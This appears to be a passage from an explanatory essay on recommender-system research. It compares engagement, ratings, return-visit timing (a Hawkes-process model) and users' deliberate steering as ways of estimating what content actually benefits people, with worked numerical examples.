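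The simulation is weak evidence about real viewers because its users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the researchers had already proved that their rule is best for such users. The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, in which real people read and judged articles, supports the underlying idea better.

In the simulations with invented items, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by their ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives. The click-based lists were tempting enough to keep people from doing something less enriching. So ranking by ratings can leave users worse off than ranking by clicks, even if ratings are a better measure of value.

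### When people come back

Ratings are scarce, but platforms record when each person visits. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, then at Meta, propose using the timing of return visits to estimate how much people benefited from earlier ones. They assume that a session that leaves people wanting more brings them back soon or not at all, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

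They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A person's visit rate at any moment is:

```
base rate + sum over past sessions of [ a1 × b1 × e^(−b1 × s) + a2 × b2 × e^(−b2 × s) ]
```

Here s is the time since the session. The average number of extra visits the session triggers is a1 through impulse (system 1) and a2 through utility (system 2). The two effects fade at rates b1 and b2, and b1 is larger. With b1 = 4 and b2 = 1 per day, two sessions might add the following to the visit rate:

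| Time since the session | Moreish session (a1 = 0.4, a2 = 0.1) | Useful session (a1 = 0.1, a2 = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.70 visits per day | 0.80 visits per day |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session triggers half an extra visit on average, so a company that only counted visits would consider them equally good. The useful session has the larger effect from about 11 hours onwards. In this example, a return two days later is stronger evidence of utility than a same-day return, which is weak evidence.

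Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the platform can separate the two effects for each person. The proof requires the effects to fade at different speeds and the content to vary enough to reveal the person's tastes. It also requires that what the person sees not depend on when they visited before. This last condition fails on most real platforms, because recommendations adapt to past behaviour. A company could meet it by showing some users randomly chosen content, as the researchers did in their simulations.

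The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. In one simulation, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each to learn the preferences of a single simulated user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar people, which would make the method more practical but less personalized.

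In the simulations, which involved no real users, ranking by estimated utility gave simulated users the highest utility possible. Ranking by engagement, which the researchers modeled as the sum of impulse and utility, gave them about half as much when impulse and utility conflicted even slightly.

#### Would habit break the method?

Some habits would not distort the model's estimate of what a person values. If someone checks an app every morning regardless of what they saw the day before, the model attributes those visits to the base rate.

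Habits formed by particular content are a serious problem for the model because it counts any lasting effect on visits as utility. This would include the effect of gossip videos that gradually train someone to open the app at every idle moment. Such habits may fade slowly, as Allcott and colleagues' experiment with phone use suggests. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. When they made impulse and utility fade equally fast in a simulation, their estimates of what the user wanted had very large errors.

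They argue that the method should still point in the right direction on average, because studies have found that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated. One of the two sources they cite is the 2015 Netflix paper by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, whose evidence is about paying members and may not apply to a free app.

The method can also underrate useful content that gives people no reason to return, such as a repair guide. In an earlier model, from *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), people visit more often when they get enough out of what they consume, but their interest declines if they consume too much. In this model, a drop in visits may therefore mean that someone has had plenty of good content and needs a rest.

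Return visits are safer to use as evidence of utility than as a target to maximize. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could increase daily users by making every session so moreish that people keep coming back on impulse alone. A company that uses their method should therefore rank content by estimated utility, not by the predicted number of visits.

### Users who steer the algorithm

Many people think about what the algorithm will show them next, as well as reacting to the items in front of them. The models so far include only the reaction to current items. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this forward-looking behavior with 750 people and a music player built for the experiment. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions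 of how the algorithm learned their tastes.

Participants who were told that the music recommender mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it mainly used listening time. People who expected recommendations behaved differently from those who did not, which suggests that they were trying to get better songs, not just following the researchers' hints. Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and several used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

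The experiment shows that people try to steer their recommendations, but it doesn't show that they succeed. The result also means that a company can't assume its old data will describe behaviour under a new ranking. If users learn that likes now matter less, they may use them differently, even if their tastes haven't changed.

#### How far ahead users have to plan

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead users must plan to steer a recommendation algorithm. In its model, a user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximizes engagement and is given the behavior of each user type, but it must infer which type a given user is.

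In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to this listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Everyone listens to the singer for longer, and most other users prefer the singer, so the algorithm plays the singer by default. If the listener refuses, the algorithm learns the listener's type and switches to calm music.

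Refusing costs the listener 8 now and gains 2 on every later recommendation, so it pays off after four more. The general condition is:

```
planning horizon > r_b / (r_b − r_a)
```

Here r_a is the reward from the tempting item and r_b is the reward from the better one. In the example, the listener has to plan at least 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead, counting the current one. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the listener would have to plan at least 10 ahead, and if they were worth 5, at least 2. People who plan less far ahead than required accept the tempting item every time, so the algorithm never learns that they would prefer something else. If enough other users share the listener's taste, the algorithm plays calm music from the start and nobody has to give up any reward.

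#### A button that costs a little

The burden is lighter if users can send a signal that costs them something, such as an extra click to show disinterest. They can then reveal their type without giving up the tempting item completely. The required horizon becomes:

```
planning horizon > ( r_b − (r_a × L − cost) ) / (r_b − r_a)
```

L is the time people spend on the better item divided by the time they spend on the tempting one. If people listen to the singer twice as long, L is 0.5. The listener can then press the button and still accept the singer's songs just under half the time. Accepting half as often cancels out listening twice as long, so the algorithm would not increase listening time by continuing to play the singer. With a cost of 1, the horizon falls from 5 to (10 − (4 − 1))/2 = 3.5.

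Reducing the effort needed to use the button shortens the horizon further, so a platform should keep it easy to find and use. The platform must also act on the clicks. The model assumes that the algorithm correctly infers exactly what a click means, but YouTube's feedback options had little effect on the videos it suggested beside the one playing.

Steering can also benefit a platform that people are trying to correct. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a group of users gives positive ratings to items they would otherwise have rated zero. If the platform measures success by the sum of all ratings, these ratings make it look more successful. Users who want to show that a feed is bad therefore do better to withhold engagement than to add it.

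### Choosing between the signals

The models recommend different data because they make different assumptions about when people's behaviour can be trusted:

| Model | Why engagement misleads | Main assumption | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues | It doesn't show how much people like an item | People choose what is best for them | Choices from varied lists |
| Anwar and colleagues | Temptation sways choices | Ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do | Ratings, and surveys about alternatives |
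| Agarwal and colleagues | Impulse also produces engagement | Impulse fades faster than utility | The timing of return visits |
| *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* | People spend longer on tempting items | People can plan ahead and stick to the plan | Refusals and deliberate clicks |

A person might watch gossip videos every evening for months, give them two stars and never click "not interested". In Besbes and colleagues' model, this person prefers gossip to the available alternatives. Anwar and colleagues' method would classify the videos as tempting but not enriching. Agarwal and colleagues' method would assign the videos high utility if they had a lasting effect on visits. The person may not click because they are content, or because they don't plan far enough ahead for clicking to seem worthwhile.

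The low rating is the only sign of a problem here, and it is the best starting point because habit can explain both the viewing and the visits. But it isn't decisive, since the person may be judging the videos as a critic would, as with Netflix's star ratings. A survey could ask whether they were glad to have spent the evening that way and what they would have done instead. If the alternative is something they value less, the gossip videos may benefit them.

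The models also lead to conflicting advice about how varied a list should be. Besbes and colleagues recommend adding unfamiliar items, since users can ignore the ones they don't want. Anwar and colleagues warn that a more varied list is more likely to contain something very tempting that users choose over a better option. A platform could test this by adding one item to some users' lists at random and surveying everyone about what they chose. If average satisfaction is lower among users who get the extra item, temptation is probably the bigger problem.

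Companies have more reason to adopt some of these ideas than others. A patient platform loses almost no engagement by trying niche items, and may even gain some. Agarwal and colleagues' method uses data that platforms already have, and people who get more out of an app may visit it more. Anwar and colleagues' recommender would sometimes send people away to do something better. A company that earns more the longer people stay has little reason to want that, even if its surveys are accurate.
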